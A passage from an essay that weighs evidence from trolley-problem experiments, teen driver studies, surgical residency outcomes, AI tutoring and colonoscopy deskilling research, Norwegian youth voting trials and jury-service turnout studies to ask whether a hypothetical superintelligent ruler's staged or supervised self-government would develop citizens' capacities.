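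The "real" shocks were also staged, using recorded videos and a person who worked for the experimenters. The participants could gain real money, but they only had to believe the victim was being shocked for their behaviour to change. This supports the suspicion that a ruler could get realistic conduct by deceiving people. It has the same drawback, since the researchers had to exclude four more people who seriously doubted the set-up.

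In a second experiment, believing the consequences were real had a different effect. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) adapted the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Participants could let five mice receive an electric shock or press a button to shock a single mouse instead. They did not know the shock was fake. Another 83 people considered the same choice as a hypothetical. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, the people who only imagined the choice were twice as likely to do nothing as those who thought it was real.

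The two experiments probably had different results because people could gain money by behaving badly in the first, while nobody could profit from hurting a mouse in the second. In the first, people who faced the real choice behaved worse than those who only imagined it. In the second, they were more willing to cause harm themselves to reduce the total harm, which many moral philosophers would approve of and some would not. People's earlier answers to ordinary trolley problems did not predict what they did about the mice, but did predict how they felt about it.

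Psychologists argued over the mouse study. Plunkett (2019) agrees that studying hypothetical judgements cannot replace studying real decisions, but questions how Bostyn and colleagues interpret their data. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, object that deciding what is right differs from deciding what to do, and that the study would be stronger if it had also asked people which choice was morally appropriate. In reply, Bostyn (2019) maintains that people react differently to real dilemmas.

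Of the research in this section, these two experiments come closest to testing public spirit, because they examine whether people will give something up or take responsibility for someone else's sake. They suggest that the river town's residents might happily pay to protect the farms downstream in a simulation, but vote differently when the money came out of their own taxes. Neither the ruler nor the residents could tell from the simulation alone how public-spirited the town was.

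That is a reason to distrust staged assemblies as a measure of character, but it does not show that real decisions improve character. Neither experiment was designed to test whether its participants became kinder afterwards. Someone who took home £100 after watching a stranger's hand jerk might be ashamed and behave better next time, or might find the next occasion easier. *Mindfulness training reduces slippery slope effects in moral decision-making and moral judgment* examines the second possibility, using a similar task with 96 choices between more money and fewer shocks for another person. Real choices probably make people more public-spirited only if something happens afterwards, such as a conversation with the farmer whose field flooded, and the experiments included nothing of that kind.

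### Turning up and preparing

This research hardly addresses Mill's third capacity, the habit of acting. In a typical experiment, the participants have already volunteered, and a researcher then gives them a task. Camerer and Hogarth point out that volunteers tend to like such tasks, and that their results may not apply to people who are required to take part. So the finding that stakes often make no difference to performance does not contradict Mill's premise about motivation, because these participants had already decided to take part.

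Most of the experiments were also short. A typical economics laboratory session lasts one to three hours, and the pressure training ranged from one session to 46. Even the two-year cricket programme is brief compared with a lifetime of citizenship. Camerer and Hogarth think the "cognitive capital" that people bring to a task, meaning their knowledge and skill, takes days or years to build. Within an afternoon, stakes can change only how hard people use the knowledge and skill they already have.

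Laboratory studies may underestimate the effect of stakes, because over a longer period people with something to gain or lose can take classes, ask for advice and practise. A resident who knew in October that the town would vote on the flood wall in April might spend the winter reading about rivers. If she knew the vote was an exercise, she would presumably do this only if she enjoyed it. This is close to Mill's claim that people do not prepare for a function they have no chance of performing, which is plausible but not tested by these experiments.

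## Learning while someone stands ready to step in

If the town's vote on the flood wall is binding but the ruler will rescue the town from a bad choice, a resident has less reason to spend the winter reading about rivers. The town still has real influence over a real decision, but someone more able can prevent the worst. Learner drivers, trainee surgeons and some people who use AI are in roughly this position.

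### What effort is worth when rescue is likely

Suppose the town has built the wall and now has to maintain it. Over a generation, floods would destroy an average of 60 houses in a careless town and 20 in a careful one. Without the ruler's help, care therefore saves D = 40 houses. If the ruler fully repairs a bad result with probability p, the careless town bears an average loss of (1 − p) × 60 houses and the careful town (1 − p) × 20, so care saves the town (1 − p) × D.

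| Chance of rescue (p) | Houses lost if careless | Houses lost if careful | Difference that care makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If the inspections and meetings burden the town as much as losing five houses would, they are worthwhile in the first two rows but not in the third. They break even when the chance of rescue is 0.875. Above that, small improvements in the ruler's reliability remove most of the remaining reason to take care. Going from 0.95 to 0.99, for example, cuts the value of care from two houses to less than half a house. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, has a similar worry about help that is too reliable.

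The residents would still find it hard to turn the ruler down, because with rescue at 0.95 even the careless town loses only three houses, while a careful town with no ruler loses 20.

The formula assumes that the ruler is equally likely to rescue the town however it behaves. If the ruler rescued only careful towns, a careless town would lose all 60 houses and a careful one would lose one, so care would be worth 59 houses, more than with no ruler at all. But the ruler would have to let 60 houses flood, including those of people who had argued for more inspections. A gentler policy would be to save every life but do nothing about the property damage. Care would still be worth 40 houses, though it would no longer save anybody from drowning.

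Rescue also affects what people learn about their mistakes. If the ruler quietly repairs 19 out of 20 bad results, the residents see only one in 20 of their mistakes. The ruler could tell them about the rest, but a report of a flood that was prevented is easier to ignore than water damage in their own homes.

### Teenagers alone at the wheel

A learner driver makes real decisions in traffic while an adult in the next seat can shout or reach for the wheel. Once the learner has a licence, they can drive alone.

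Pnina Gershon and colleagues (2018) put cameras and sensors in family cars in Virginia. They followed 90 teenagers from the learner's permit through their first year of driving independently, and recorded 131 parents for comparison. NICHD, the American child-health institute whose researchers led the study, summarises it in *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver’s license*. As learners, the teenagers were about as safe as adults. In their first three months with a licence, they were eight times as likely to crash or nearly crash as in their last three months with a permit. Risky driving, such as sudden braking and hard turns, became four times as likely.

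Much of the jump after licensing must come from the change in the new drivers' situation, since nobody loses a skill the day they get a licence. The jump therefore doesn't show that months of practice with a guardian taught them little about driving without one.

Part of that change is the loss of a second person watching the road. Simons-Morton and Ehsani (2016), in *Learning to Drive Safely*, report that an adult passenger lowers the crash risk of drivers of all ages, presumably by helping to watch the road. Gershon told the reporter Lisa Rapaport that licensed teenagers drive more safely with a parent in the passenger seat, even when the parent is presumably no longer teaching. A learner's good record is therefore partly due to the parent's presence.

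Newly licensed teenagers may also make riskier trips, at night or with friends in the car. Teenage passengers, particularly two or more, double a new teenage driver's risk of a fatal crash. The Virginia study compared rates, so the jump does not simply reflect more driving. Rougher driving was more common by day and on dry roads than at night or in the wet, so bad conditions do not explain it either. The teenagers apparently could drive gently when conditions worried them but often chose not to.

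Actual crashes were fairly rare. Ehsani, Gershon and colleagues, who evidently studied the same group in *Learner Driver Experience and Teenagers’ Crash Risk*, counted nine crashes in the learner period and 49 more serious ones in the first year of independent driving, when each teenager drove nearly four times as far. The eightfold figure probably comes mostly from near-crashes.

The rougher driving fits poorly with the rescue model, whose formula predicts that teenagers will take more care once nobody is there to save them. The likely reason is that a parent in the car judges the driver as well as standing ready to help. When the parent leaves, mistakes become more final, but the driver also no longer has to answer for each one on the spot. Because both conditions change together, the study cannot isolate the effect of finality. It does suggest that a town that governs itself responsibly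 while a ruler watches might do so less responsibly once the ruler stops watching.

### What the passenger seat prevents

Simons-Morton and Ehsani think supervision also leaves gaps in what learners can do. Recordings of practice drives show that much of what parents say is what the paper calls co-driving, such as telling the learner to turn left, slow down before the corner or put the phone away. This keeps everyone safe, but the parent makes the decisions and the learner only carries them out. Some lessons, such as what happens when a driver's attention wanders, are almost impossible to teach this way because no responsible parent would let the learner be distracted for long enough to find out.

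Ehsani and colleagues found some evidence that learners benefit when supervisors leave room for mistakes. They counted vehicle-control errors in short video clips from each teenager's first ten hours of driving practice. Teenagers who made about six and a half more of these errors than others later crashed at less than half the rate. Ehsani and colleagues suggest that learners can learn from mistakes that aren't catastrophic, which is an argument for a guardian who prevents only catastrophic ones.

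The result is fragile, because only 28 of the 82 teenagers who completed the study had a crash serious enough to count. Parents who allow more mistakes may also differ in other ways, for example by starting their teenagers on harder roads. Learners who braked and swerved sharply in practice went on to crash more often, so not all rough driving was a good sign.

It is also unclear how quickly driving alone fills the gaps. In the Virginia study, the rate of crashes and near-crashes did not fall during the first year, though NICHD notes that a fall would be expected if the teenagers were learning from experience. Larger datasets do show a fall, steepest in the first six months or 1,000 miles. An earlier study of 42 new drivers, which Simons-Morton and Ehsani describe, may explain the difference. About a third of the drivers had few or no crashes or near-crashes from the start, a third had many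 and never improved, and a third had many for six months and then improved rapidly. In a group like this, an average could easily hide the last third's improvement.

### Withdrawing the supervisor in stages

Graduated licensing is meant to make the change from supervised to solo driving less abrupt. Places that use it, including much of North America and Australia, require a long learner period and then restrict independent driving for about a year to keep new drivers out of the most dangerous conditions. During that year, drivers have no supervisor to step in, so they make final decisions before they face the greatest risks.

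The policy works, at least as a safety measure. Simons-Morton and Ehsani report that evaluations find fewer crashes, particularly under stricter rules, and *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* credits the laws with reducing deaths among young drivers. It is much less certain that the laws work by making teenagers better drivers. Stricter rules also delay licences and keep teenagers off dangerous roads, and nobody has worked out how much each part contributes. Similarly, if a town had fewer floods because the ruler had moved its riskiest streets uphill, the townspeople would be safer but no more capable.

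Evidence from New Jersey suggests that waiting cannot replace experience. The AAA Foundation, a road-safety charity, found that people who got their licences later had a less steep pattern of crashes in their first months, but waiting brought no further benefit once they had six months' experience.

Longer supervised practice has mixed results. Ehsani and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which learners with about 120 hours of practice later had roughly half as many crashes as those with about 50, and an American one in which the amount of practice made no difference. We learn little from either study about the quality of the practice. *HazAPP* (O'Neal, Mucciolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of an online programme that encourages parents to teach learners to anticipate hazards, because few parents now do so regularly. If the programme helps, some of the gap would come from poor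 teaching, which a superintelligent ruler could presumably avoid.

### Surgeons with a consultant nearby

Hospitals withdraw supervision more slowly than parents do, and they can keep someone ready to step in when the trainee operates alone. *Comparing Early and Long-Term Outcomes* (Kumar, Rao and colleagues, 2026) examined ten years of heart surgery at a British hospital. In 803 operations, a senior resident (a doctor near the end of specialist training) did the critical work without a consultant joining in at any point. The researchers matched each of these with a consultant's operation on a patient at similar risk.

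The residents' patients did at least as well. Six of them (0.7 per cent) died in hospital, compared with twelve (1.5 per cent) of the consultants' patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Survival over the following years was also similar.

A supervising consultant stayed out of these operations only while everything was going well, so Kumar and colleagues overstate the residents' independence when they call the operations "truly autonomous". In another 114 operations, a consultant joined partway through, because of complications or to help the work along, and the comparison leaves these out. So about one in eight of the operations that began without a consultant ended with one. Excluding them removes some of the cases most likely to have gone badly, which makes the residents' results look better than they would have been with no one to step in. The matching was also imperfect,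 because residents still did more of the simpler operations.

Even so, the prospect of rescue does not seem to have made the residents careless. They had other reasons to take care that the formula leaves out, including concern for the patient and for a consultant's opinion of them. They had also earned their independence, typically by training in heart surgery for at least six years and leading more than 150 operations under direct supervision.

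Other comparisons mostly confirm that hospitals can delegate safely when they choose which cases to delegate. *Examining the Applicability of Surgical Coaching Rules for Resident Autonomy* covers 2,000 operations at a remote hospital. None of the patients whose surgeons were primarily residents died, but the senior surgeons' patients had more illnesses to begin with. *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* includes a large study that found residents could safely manage patients' airways with "adequate rescue options", so the patients' safety also depended on the person standing ready to step in.

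Trainees' readiness for independent work is more worrying. *Models and Metrics for Medical Education in Urology* gathers several surveys and reports a 44 per cent fall in the urology operations that residents complete autonomously. Among chief residents, 64 per cent said they could not remove part of a kidney with a surgical robot on their own. In another survey, directors of advanced training posts gave answers implying that 66 per cent of new arrivals were not ready to operate unsupervised for half an hour.

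Only 7.7 per cent of surgical residents felt confident doing common procedures independently, and those residents had done significantly more operations without assistance than the others. That fits the idea that independence builds readiness, but supervisors may give more independence to residents who already seem ready. Confidence is also a poor measure of skill, as the nurses who rated themselves highly after extra simulation showed. None of these studies follows surgeons long enough to show whether those who had more independence in training became better consultants.

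### After the AI help stops

A parent or consultant usually knows that the learner must eventually manage alone and so can hold back, but an AI system that answers every question holds back only if somebody designs it to.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to compare the two designs. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in the autumn of 2023. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another also had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which drew on material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

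Bastani and colleagues found that pupils did better while they had AI. When they later worked without it, those who had used GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had only had textbooks. They had used the program as a "crutch" during practice. Pupils who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same as the textbook group.

The rescue model explains the practice sessions quite well. An answer was always available, so a pupil's own effort made little difference to whether the exercise came out right. The model cannot explain the later test, because nobody could rescue the pupils there and they had every reason to try. By then they lacked the skill they would have gained by struggling earlier, and restoring the incentive did not supply it.

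GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the 17 per cent may not apply to current models. A tutor that makes fewer mistakes could be more useful, but it would also give pupils less reason to check its answers.

Unlike the pupils, who were learning something new, experienced people might lose a skill they already have. The best-known evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths that could become cancer, such as adenomas. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, before and after the centres introduced such a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that the share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

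If that fall reflects lost skill, it is serious, because it means doctors missed growths when they worked without AI. But the study covered only three months before and three months after the change and did not assign examinations at random, so differences in patients or season could explain some of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, had 13 doctors work first without AI, then with a system called GI Genius, and then without it again. They recorded how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 5,013 examinations:

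| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the only clear change was that the less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Neither group was detectably better or worse at the end than at the start.

This is reassuring about experienced doctors, though the system had not improved their results, so perhaps they never relied on it. It is less reassuring about the others. Their first and last phases were nearly a year and a half apart on average, and one might have hoped that so much practice would make them better. Without a comparison group that never used AI, nobody can say whether using it slowed their learning. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, too few to conclude much from.

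Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies addressed different questions. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work. The loss may therefore fade once doctors stop using the AI.

### If the guardian never leaves

Withdrawing supervision in stages seems a sensible way to prepare people for independence. It keeps early mistakes small, and the surgeons show that people can do difficult work well with someone ready to step in. But people still need a period alone. Simons-Morton and Ehsani argue that new drivers will always have to learn some things without an instructor in the car, however good the instruction.

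A permanent ruler could imitate the early stages. As the town gained experience, the ruler might reduce the chance of rescue from 0.95 to 0.5, so that taking care would save an expected 20 houses instead of two. But residents would have to believe that rescue had become less likely. Unlike a parent who stays at home and cannot reach the brake, a superintelligent ruler could always intervene in a flood, and residents would expect a kind ruler to do so despite a promise not to. A single rescue after such a promise could undo years of gradual withdrawal.

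The ruler would do better to withdraw completely from some matters, much as graduated licensing lets new drivers go out alone under restrictions. It could leave paving, drains and perhaps the clinic entirely to the town, and never repair the results. The residents' decisions on those matters would then be final, and they could learn what people learn only when no one will step in. They would always handle floods and epidemics under the ruler's supervision.

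Learners with a parent beside them drive about as safely as adults, and a town that always had its ruler would never have to govern itself alone. If safety were all that mattered, a town's inability to do so would hardly be a problem. It would matter only if the ruler failed, or if, as Mill thought, people are worse off without that capacity even when things go well. In either case, a ruler who steps back from everything except the serious decisions postpones the problem indefinitely.

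It might also weaken the earlier stages. Learner drivers put up with co-driving because a licence is coming, and residents in surgery expect to become consultants. The Polish doctors come closest to having help with no planned end, and theirs is the study in which unaided performance fell. It is only one study, and not a strong one, but a ruler that meant to stay should give it more weight than the Norwegian trial, because the help in that trial ended.

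## Classroom politics and mock votes compared with real ones

Schools and courts provide more direct evidence about political practice than cockpits and hospitals do. Many schools stage elections and legislatures, and Norway has let some pupils vote in a real election as well as a mock one. Juries give ordinary people a real public decision to make. Because some trials end before the jury can decide, researchers can also compare jurors who got to decide with jurors who didn't, which is close to an experiment.

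Some of these studies measured knowledge, others measured confidence, and others measured later participation. Knowledge contributes to practical judgement, and later participation is some evidence of the habit of acting. Confidence is not good evidence of practical judgement or the habit of acting unless it changes what people do.

### Simulated legislatures

American high-school pupils can take Advanced Placement courses, which are at college level and end in a national examination. Parker and Lo's *Reinventing the High School Government Course* describes a version of the government course, called Knowledge in Action, in which pupils spend weeks at a time on political simulations. *The Impact of Project-Based Learning on AP Exam Performance*, by Saavedra, Lock Morgan and colleagues, compared this course and a similarly designed environmental science course with ordinary lecture-based teaching.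 The trial randomly assigned groups rather than individual pupils. It involved 89 teachers in 76 schools and about 3,500 pupils, according to USC Dornsife's *Researcher investigates a new approach to Advanced Placement teaching and learning*.

Pupils on the project courses did better in the examinations for both subjects. PBLWorks, which promotes this kind of teaching, puts the advantage at 8 percentage points in the first year and 10 in the second.

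Weeks of simulated politics can therefore teach people about government better than lectures do. But pupils also improved in environmental science, so the gains may come from active projects in general rather than from simulated politics. Neither kind of classroom in the trial gave pupils a real public decision to make, so the trial does not show whether a class advising an actual town council would have learned more or less than these classes did.

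An exam also tests only what pupils know. When the researchers registered the trial, they listed civic engagement as a separate aim (Morgan, Rapaport and Saavedra, *Knowledge in Action Efficacy and Maturation Studies*, 2023). That was sensible, because a pupil could get full marks on questions about the powers of Congress and still never vote.

Simulations also seem to make students more confident. *Simulations Build Efficacy* (2014) describes a four-week congressional committee simulation at two liberal arts colleges. Afterwards, students rated themselves better at understanding the political process, persuading others and working with diverse groups. But these students were already knowledgeable and confident, and the study relied on self-ratings from before and after the course, so, as with the nurses, their greater confidence may not reflect greater skill.

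Few studies follow students long enough to see what they do later. In *Becoming Congress*, Bernstein and Meizlish (2003) followed students for three years, comparing those whose American government course included a role-playing simulation with those whose course did not. Three years is a reasonable time to look for a change in habits, but the students reported their own knowledge, cynicism and participation. They also were not randomly assigned to the courses, so even a lasting difference between the groups might be due to the students or their teachers rather than the simulation.

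Political scientists still recommend classroom simulations. Craig, Dennehy and colleagues (2026) say in *The Senate Sandbox* that simulations can engage students deeply and build strong relationships between them. These are good reasons for a teacher to use one, but a ruler would need to know whether any of that engagement continues outside the classroom.

### A real vote for pupils who already had a mock one

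Norwegian high schools hold mock elections before every national and local election. In 2011 the government also let 16- and 17-year-olds vote in the real municipal elections in 20 municipalities and in Longyearbyen, an Arctic settlement. They could not stand for the council or vote in the county elections held at the same time. In *Stemmerett for 16-åringer* ("Votes for 16-year-olds"), Bergh (2014) examines whether a real vote made them more politically mature. Because the mock elections took place throughout the country, the trial comes close to showing what a real vote adds to a staged one.

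Bergh could not simply compare the trial municipalities with the others, because the ministry had favoured places that already tried to involve young people in local affairs. He looked instead at the gap between 16- and 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds, who could vote everywhere. If having a vote makes people take politics more seriously, the younger group should lag behind in most of Norway but catch up where the trial took place. His data came from an online survey of 30,758 pupils, of whom 1,803 were 16- and 17-year-olds with a real vote. The shares who said they were very or somewhat interested in politics were:

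| Where pupils lived | Aged 16–17 | Aged 18 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the trial | 37.3% | 41.9% | 4.6 points |
| Trial municipalities | 40.9% | 44.4% | 3.5 points |

The younger pupils did not catch up. Bergh also measured how well pupils thought they and others could understand politics, how consistent their opinions were, and how well those opinions matched the party they chose. The results for party choice were mixed, but the gap did not clearly shrink on any of these measures, and on some it was larger in the trial municipalities. He concludes that voting rights do not affect the political maturity of this age group.

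That conclusion is too strong for the data on interest. The gap was 1.1 points smaller in the trial municipalities, but with this many pupils the margin of error is about 4.4 points either way. The true effect could be zero or large enough to close the gap completely. The other measures make a large effect less likely, since they mostly point in the opposite direction, but they don't rule out a modest one.

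The trial also gave the pupils only one vote, in Norway's most local election. Bergh had no measure of political knowledge, because the standard questions concern national politics. He contrasts his results with Austrian research, which found that 16- and 17-year-olds became more politically mature after Austria permanently lowered its voting age to 16 in 2007. A permanent right to vote may increase political maturity more than a single vote does. But Bergh notes that one of the main Austrian studies included only 50 people aged 16 or 17.

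In the trial municipalities, 58 per cent of the new voters turned out, compared with 46 per cent of people aged 18 to 21. Bergh could not tell whether this reflected real engagement or the novelty of the trial. Turnout also varied a lot between municipalities, probably because some local officials worked harder to encourage it. The trial does not seem to have started a habit of voting. Statistics Norway tracked the group up to the local elections of 2019 and found that they voted no more than people of the same age had in earlier elections.

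The Norwegian Government's *Reduced voting age trials*, which also covers a second trial in 2015, likewise reports no evidence of a lasting effect on turnout. It reports that the most concrete result was that voters elected more young politicians. If so, the trials may have helped the few young people who won seats most, since councillors have to make decisions every month and defend them afterwards.

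In the survey, 85 per cent of the pupils who could vote in both the mock and the real election said they chose the same party in each. Imagined and real choices about electric shocks differed much more, probably because sparing a stranger costs money, whereas voting honestly costs nothing in either kind of election. A mock election seems to be a fairly accurate rehearsal of choosing a party, which may be why a real one added so little.

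Mill expected education to make people demand control of their own affairs. Yet by 2011 Norwegian schools had held mock elections for at least two decades, and more of the 16- and 17-year-olds in the survey opposed lowering the voting age than supported it. But they would get the vote within two years anyway, so they had less reason to press for it than a permanent ruler's subjects would.

### Jurors who decided and jurors who went home

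Mill and Tocqueville both thought that jury service made people better citizens. Juries are unusually good for testing this, because a court summons people whether or not they like politics, and chance then largely determines what happens to them. Some jurors reach a verdict. Others serve as alternates, who hear the evidence but help decide the case only if a regular juror drops out. Some trials end without a verdict because the defendant pleads guilty partway through or the judge dismisses the case.

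In *Civic Awakening in the Jury Room*, Gastil, Deess and Weiser (2002) compared 794 jurors from 110 criminal trials in Thurston County, Washington. They matched court lists to public voting records, so they did not have to rely on jurors' own reports of voting. After allowing for how often people had voted before, turnout in later elections was about 10 percentage points higher among jurors who reached a verdict than among the rest, who included alternates, jurors whose trials ended early, and members of juries that could not agree. They concluded that taking part in public life leads to further participation, but only when the experience is conclusive.

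This is nearly what Mill's premise about motivation would predict. The jurors had all answered a summons and sat in the same kind of courtroom, and differed mainly in whether they had settled anything. Alternates are especially informative because they received almost the same lesson about the law as regular jurors but had no influence over the outcome.

A larger study by much the same team changed the picture. Gastil, Deess and colleagues (2008), in *Jury Service and Electoral Participation*, collected records of 13,237 jurors from eight counties across the United States and matched about two-thirds of them to voting histories. This time they separated the different endings, and compared each with trials that stopped before the jury could begin its discussions. The only clear effects were among people who had sat on criminal trials and had previously voted in fewer than half of elections:

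| How jury service ended | Later turnout compared with cancelled trials |
|---|---|
| Hung jury, on at least one charge | 6.8 points higher |
| Verdict | 4.3 points higher |
| Served as an alternate | 2.2 points higher, not significant |
| Defendant pleaded guilty | 1.9 points higher, not significant |

Jurors who failed to reach a verdict gained at least as much as those who reached one. Hung juries had argued for nine hours on average, compared with three and a half for juries that agreed, and were much more likely to have asked the judge for help. In both studies, jurors who had more charges to consider also voted more afterwards. Gastil and colleagues therefore credit the discussion in the jury room rather than the verdict.

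If they are right, the study is weaker evidence about consequences than it first seemed. Unlike the others, the jurors who deliberated had power over the defendant, but they had also argued for hours with strangers about what was true and fair. A staged setting can provide that kind of argument. The study had no group that heard the same evidence and argued for as long while knowing that its verdict would not count, so it can't isolate the effect of the power.

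Members of the hung juries believed, as they argued, that somebody's liberty depended on them, and their failure to agree meant that the defendant was not convicted, at least on that occasion. So the hung-jury result doesn't show that consequences are unimportant either. It suggests that people don't have to see their efforts succeed, though they may still need to believe the decision is theirs.

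The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. The 4.3-point gain after a verdict is significant only by a lenient test, and the estimate for alternates is so imprecise that they may have gained just as much. Another sample, from King County, Washington, showed a gain of 4 to 5 points from deliberating, again only among infrequent voters and by the same lenient test. The three similar results are more convincing together than any one of them is alone.

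Turnout is also a narrow measure. Voting more often may be a small part of the habit of acting, but it is little evidence of whether jurors judged public questions better or cared more about other people. In interviews with 12 recent jurors, nine compared jury service to voting. One said that if everybody did a little, it would not be so hard on those who give their time. That sounds like public spirit, but these jurors were volunteers, and some may have thought so before they served.

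### Verdicts that a judge can change

Jurors in civil cases, such as contract and injury disputes, showed no overall gain from deliberating. This would have surprised Tocqueville, who praised the civil jury more than the criminal jury. One possible explanation is that judges can set aside a civil jury's verdict and regularly adjust the damages it awards. If this makes jurors try less hard, civil juries would be some of the best evidence that letting someone override a group's decisions does harm.

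Civil trials differ from criminal ones in many other ways. Hans, Gastil and Feller (2014), in *Deliberative Democracy and the American Civil Jury*, note that civil trials usually concern private disputes, that the public thinks less of them, and that many states let civil juries decide by majority. Jurors also may not know what the judge can do to their award. The difference is consistent with overrides discouraging people, but it doesn't show that they do.

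Hans and colleagues reanalysed the records of 3,378 civil jurors to see whether some kinds of case increased jurors' voting more than others. Jurors on juries that had to be unanimous increased their voting more than those who could decide by majority. This may be because each juror had more influence, since a single juror can block a verdict under unanimity. Hans and colleagues could not separate the effect of the rule from other differences between states, because only Colorado and North Carolina in this sample required unanimity.

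Oddly, turnout rose most among people on juries that had to be unanimous but who never got to deliberate. Their turnout rose by about 15 points, compared with 8 for those who did deliberate. Hans and colleagues suggest that jurors follow a trial differently when they expect to have to reach agreement. Very few people were in this position, so the result may be a fluke. If it is real, expecting to decide a case can affect turnout as much as deciding one.

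Jurors in car accident cases increased their turnout by about 2 points, while those in contract cases and other injury cases increased theirs by nearly 6. The pattern was similar when the analysis allowed for differences between states. Hans and colleagues warn that the quick, low-stakes civil juries some reformers have proposed might have no civic benefit. This gives a ruler some reason to doubt that handing over decisions about park benches would achieve much. The evidence is indirect, though, because a car accident can matter enormously to the people in it, and such cases may lack public importance rather than high stakes.

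### If one vote hardly counts

Someone who favours staged self-government could reply with the parity objection, which applies the same argument to real democracy. Mill's premise about motivation requires some prospect of influence, but one person's vote in a national election almost never decides anything. If negligible influence stunts people, it should stunt the citizens of real democracies too. If it does not, a mock election's lack of influence cannot be what is wrong with it.

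A rough calculation shows how little influence one vote has. Suppose a ballot has two options, and one side's share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 45 and 55 per cent. With N voters, that range contains about N/10 possible results, and only one is an exact tie. One more vote therefore has about a 10/N chance of deciding the outcome. Persuading 20 people to change sides is about 20 times as likely to decide it.

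| Number of voters | Chance that one more vote decides | Chance that persuading 20 people decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (the river town) | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10 |
| 30 million | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 150,000 |

These are the chances in a close contest. Where one side is clearly ahead, they are much smaller.

Mill can accept much of the objection, because he never expected people to learn mainly from national elections. He relied on juries and local offices, where one person's influence is considerable. When a verdict must be unanimous, a single juror can block it, and a resident of the river town who talks to 20 neighbours about the clinic has a real chance of changing the result. The evidence weakly supports this view. Norwegian teenagers showed no detectable development from having one vote among thousands, while people who had spent a few hours on a criminal jury seem to have voted more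 for years afterward.

However, accepting the objection weakens Mill's case against a ruler that takes over only national affairs. If national voting teaches people little, they lose little education when it ends, provided they keep their juries and town councils. This defence of the ruler relies on people still making real decisions locally, so it doesn't support replacing juries and councils with simulations.

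Thirty million voters can together remove a government, even though any one of them could have stayed at home without changing the result. A mock election can't remove anybody, however many people take part. A citizen who thinks of voting as doing her share of something "we" are doing therefore has a reason to take part in the real election that she does not have in the mock one.

But the group's power gives her little reason to study, because the group will almost certainly decide the same way whether she spends an evening on the tax proposals or watches television. If people cared only about the effect of their own effort, the parity objection would be correct about national elections, but hardly anyone would vote in them. Many people do vote, some presumably from a sense of duty, as the jurors who compared the two activities suggest. It is hard to have such a duty in a mock vote, because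 nothing is being decided. This evidence can't show whether a sense of duty also makes people think carefully before they vote.

The objection is also only about influence. A voter whose ballot changed nothing still pays the new tax or loses the local school, which nobody does because of a mock election, and her neighbours may ask how she could have voted for it. Living with a result gives people some reason to understand it even if they could not have changed it, although this is also true of people under a despot.

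If a superintelligent ruler kept all national decisions for itself, the electorate as a whole would be in the position of pupils in a mock election. The comparison could favour the ruler more in local affairs. If a town of 2,000 voters decides whether to build a clinic, and the ruler lets the decision stand, each resident has far more influence than in a national election.

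## Cases of self-government granted from above

People in authority have sometimes made offers like those the river town's ruler might make. Reformers in New York State let teenagers, and later prisoners, elect officials and hold courts. The administrator of a Connecticut nursing home told some residents to take responsibility for themselves. A British viceroy planned a network of local boards across India to train Indians in government. The Chinese state let villagers elect their leaders, then restricted what those leaders could do.

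The same four questions apply to each case: what people could decide, who could override them, what happened when they disagreed with their superior, and whether their capacities grew. The last is the hardest to answer, because hardly anyone measured those capacities (practical judgement, public spirit and the habit of acting) both before and after the grant. The cases are also not a random sample. They are well known because they had energetic founders or large consequences, and a warden who tried something similar for a month and gave up probably left no record. Superiors also tend to grant self-government to people they already think capable of it, so later competence may not be the result of the grant.

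### Teenagers with a court and a jail

William R. George, a New York businessman, ran a country camp for children from city slums. In 1895 it became the George Junior Republic, in Freeville, New York. According to The MIT Press Reader's *When Kids Ran the World*, its citizens were between 14 and 21, and most were immigrants or poor. They elected their rulers, made and enforced laws, carried on business, and staffed a legislature, a courthouse and a jail. Baedeker's guide to the United States described the place as worth a detour.

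Similar communities sprang up across the country. *States of Childhood* (Light, 2020) describes them as simulated cities, states and nations in which children played legislators, police officers, bankers and shopkeepers. But the children also did real work there, such as passing laws, growing food and putting up buildings.

A junior republic was therefore partly staged and partly low-stakes. Adults had invented the nation for the young people in it, but a boy in its jail really was locked up, and a badly built wall stayed that way. Unlike people in a simulation that resets, the citizens had to live under the laws they passed. A designer can evidently invent an institution that still has many real consequences.

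The republic's laws had no force outside it, and adults remained responsible for the children and the institution. Its successor at Freeville is a residential treatment centre for adolescents, a change that adults presumably decided on. The citizens also knew that their time in the republic would end. Like learner drivers, they were preparing for what came next. At 21 they would leave for a country where most of the men, at least, could vote.

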